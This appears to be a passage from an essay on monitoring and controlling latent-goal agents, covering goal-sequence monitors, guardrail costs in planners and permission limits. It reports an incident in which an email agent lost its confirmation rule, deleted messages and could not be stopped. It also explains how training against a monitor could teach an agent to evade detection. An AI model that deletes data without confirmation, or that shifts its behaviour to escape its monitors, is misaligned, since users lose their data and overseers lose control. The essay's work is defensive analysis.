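A monitor that judges an agent's goals one at a time can approve a harmful sequence. Suppose a household robot sets itself three goals in a row: to stand at the front door, to have the door open, and to stand in the kitchen. The monitor would approve all three, since the robot might do each of them while delivering a parcel. But in this order they leave the door open and unattended, and a small child could walk out.

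Sheth and colleagues describe a similar problem in systems with several interacting agents or tools, where the whole system can do harm even if each part is acceptable on its own. The Ms. Pacman study suggests that people would also struggle to judge a plan one step at a time. Participants performed close to chance with the two explanations that covered only the next action. They did best with the video, which showed a longer stretch of behaviour but also differed from the other explanations in format.

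A monitor therefore has to judge sequences of goals. It can keep a running record of what the agent has changed and apply rules to that record. For example, a rule that the robot must not leave the hall while the front door is open would cover every sequence with that result. The monitor can't rely on a list of prohibited sequences, because even 100 types of goal can form 10 billion sequences of five. It could also simulate the next few goals with the agent's world model and apply the rules to the predicted result.

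Ten of Director's goals cover only 1.6 seconds, so a five-minute errand would produce a sequence of 1,875. The monitor could shorten this record by merging consecutive goals with the same reading into one entry, such as "heading for the purple wall, 12 seconds". A person or a language model could then review the errand for harms that no rule covers. But reading errors would accumulate. If each of 20 entries had a 95% chance of being right and the errors were independent, all 20 would be right only about 36% of the time.

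### Keeping verdicts out of training

Klissarov and colleagues hope that people will be able to follow an agent's reasoning at the level of its subgoals and provide corrective feedback. Penalising the agent for every goal a monitor flags would be the obvious way to use the monitor for this, but training would then favour any change that reduces the number of flags. That number would fall if the agent gave up the unwanted goals, but also if its vectors shifted so that the monitor no longer detected what mattered about them.

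The best response is to keep the monitor's output out of training. Engineers can use it to stop the agent or start an investigation, and then correct the cause, such as a mistake in the task reward. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If engineers keep adjusting the agent and release the first version that raises no flags, they are still selecting for an agent that doesn't trigger the monitor, though much less strongly than training would. They could hold back a second monitor, built differently, and use it only to check whether the first still works.

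### Creativity and control

These difficulties are especially serious for open-ended AI, which keeps producing new behaviours, solutions or goals without a fixed end point. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that such systems involve a basic tension between creativity and control. They distinguish between what the designer wants, what the system rewards and what the resulting agents try to do, all of which can differ. For example, biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, but it produced people who want sugar and use birth control.

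The designer of an open-ended system therefore has only indirect influence over what it produces. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this role to regulating an economy. They don't regard every divergence from the original objective as bad, since much of what people value came from pursuing aims other than reproduction. Attempts to influence living systems have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest damaged wildlife and didn't control the pest.

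Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations and propose experiments instead. One is to run a system for a while, make several copies, and let each continue with different random choices. With an agent like Director, researchers could compare the goals that the copies eventually set. If the goals were similar, engineers could learn from one run what to monitor in the next. If they diverged widely, a goal reader tested on one copy might be of little use for another.

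Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer. Let $\ell(t, T)$ be the observer's error in predicting what the system will produce at time $T$, having seen everything up to time $t$. The system is novel if, for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is a still later $T'$ with

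$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

A system is novel if an observer who stops learning will keep meeting things that are harder to predict. It is learnable if seeing more of its history always improves the observer's predictions. It is open-ended if it is both.

Sheth and colleagues use this definition to argue that a safety judgement can go out of date. Engineers may correctly find that a system's current products carry little risk, but later products may exceed their risk limit. This supports testing an agent repeatedly, but it doesn't show that a frozen reader must fail. The definition concerns predicting what will come next, whereas a reader interprets a goal that the agent has already set. A goal to visit the purple wall could be completely unexpected and still easy to recognise. The definition is a bigger problem for anyone who has to decide in advance which goals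 to prohibit.

Existing agents also run out of novelty. Hughes and colleagues describe AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a very large set of simulated worlds, but whose new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. Director's task reward also gives its goals a fixed purpose, so someone who knows the task can predict more about them than about the goals of an agent that seeks only novelty.

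Hughes and colleagues believe that open-endedness is necessary for superhuman AI and that safety research has to proceed alongside it. They describe open-ended systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design" and want them to alert people to unexpected and possibly important results. They also argue that a system stops being open-ended for people who can no longer understand it, because they can't learn from it. In their view, understanding is therefore necessary for usefulness as well as safety. But a robot might still clean a house well after its owners had lost track of why it did things in a certain order, so its usefulness would not guarantee that anyone understood it.

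Sheth and colleagues go further and argue that safety research must come before deployment. They claim that improving any two of a system's speed, novelty and safety necessarily reduces the third. Their main example is OpenClaw's public collection of add-on skills, which grew to more than 5,400 within 60 days, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows that security can lag behind rapid growth, but not that it has to. A better monitor might allow more exploration at the same level of risk.

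### Guardrails in the planner

Designers could also try to make some results unattractive to the agent whatever its current goal. In a 2022 position paper on autonomous machine intelligence, Yann LeCun proposed an agent that plans by searching for actions whose predicted results have a low cost. The designers specify part of this cost, and learning can't change it. A term in the cost that keeps the agent within safe limits is called a guardrail objective. In a planner that works with latent vectors, it could take the form

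$$\min_{a_{1:h}} \; \lVert \hat{z}_h - z_g \rVert + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{h} G(\hat{z}_t)$$

where $\hat{z}_t$ is the predicted latent state after $t$ actions, $z_g$ is the goal, $G$ estimates the danger in a state, and $\lambda$ sets how much the danger counts.

Suppose a robot can take a short route past some people or a longer one around them. The short route would end 0.2 from the goal and the longer one 0.5, and $\lambda$ is 1. If the latent states include the people, $G$ might add 0.9 for the short route and 0.1 for the longer one. The totals are 1.1 and 0.6, so the robot takes the longer route. If the encoder has dropped the people, $G$ cannot distinguish the routes and might add 0.4 to both. The totals are then 0.6 and 0.9, so the robot takes the short route, as it would have done without the guardrail.

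A guardrail therefore works only if the guarded property can be read from the latent state. Engineers can check this by training a probe for the property and testing it on both encoded and predicted states. Reading the property is often easier than reading goals, because people can label it directly in camera frames. A guardrail also applies to goals that nobody has foreseen.

Two problems remain even if the property is readable. Freezing $G$ doesn't keep its meaning constant if the encoder keeps training, because the same numbers may come to represent something else. The planner also searches for plans with a low total cost, so it may find states where $G$ wrongly indicates little danger, much as H-JEPA's search found plans that looked better than they were.

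### Limiting what the agent can do

Another view is that monitors should judge the agent's behaviour and limit its permissions, whatever its goals are. A robot limited to half a metre per second and locked out of the kitchen can't rush into the kitchen under any latent goal. These limits need no decoder and don't become outdated when the latent code changes. Engineers can enforce them with hardware and sensors outside the agent's networks.

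Another OpenClaw incident supports this view. According to Sheth and colleagues, an agent had instructions to ask for confirmation before acting on a user's email. When its working memory filled up, it dropped the instruction and began deleting messages, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. If the email account itself had required confirmation for each deletion, losing the instruction would have mattered much less. Sheth and colleagues recommend such restrictions on consequential actions, for example keeping agents in isolated test environments, while oversight methods improve.

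Permissions also have limits. A robot that may never open the front door can't accept a parcel, but if it's allowed to open the door, it could leave it open. Actions that are each allowed can together cause harm, just as goals can, so a behaviour monitor also has to evaluate sequences. It may detect a problem only after the agent has started to cause it, whereas reading a distant goal can give some warning.

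Designers can combine the two approaches by letting a goal reading tighten the limits but never relax them. If the household robot sets an unfamiliar goal, the monitor could halve the robot's top speed until someone has reviewed the log. A false alarm would delay the robot temporarily. If the monitor missed a harmful goal, the normal speed limit would still apply and the kitchen would stay locked.
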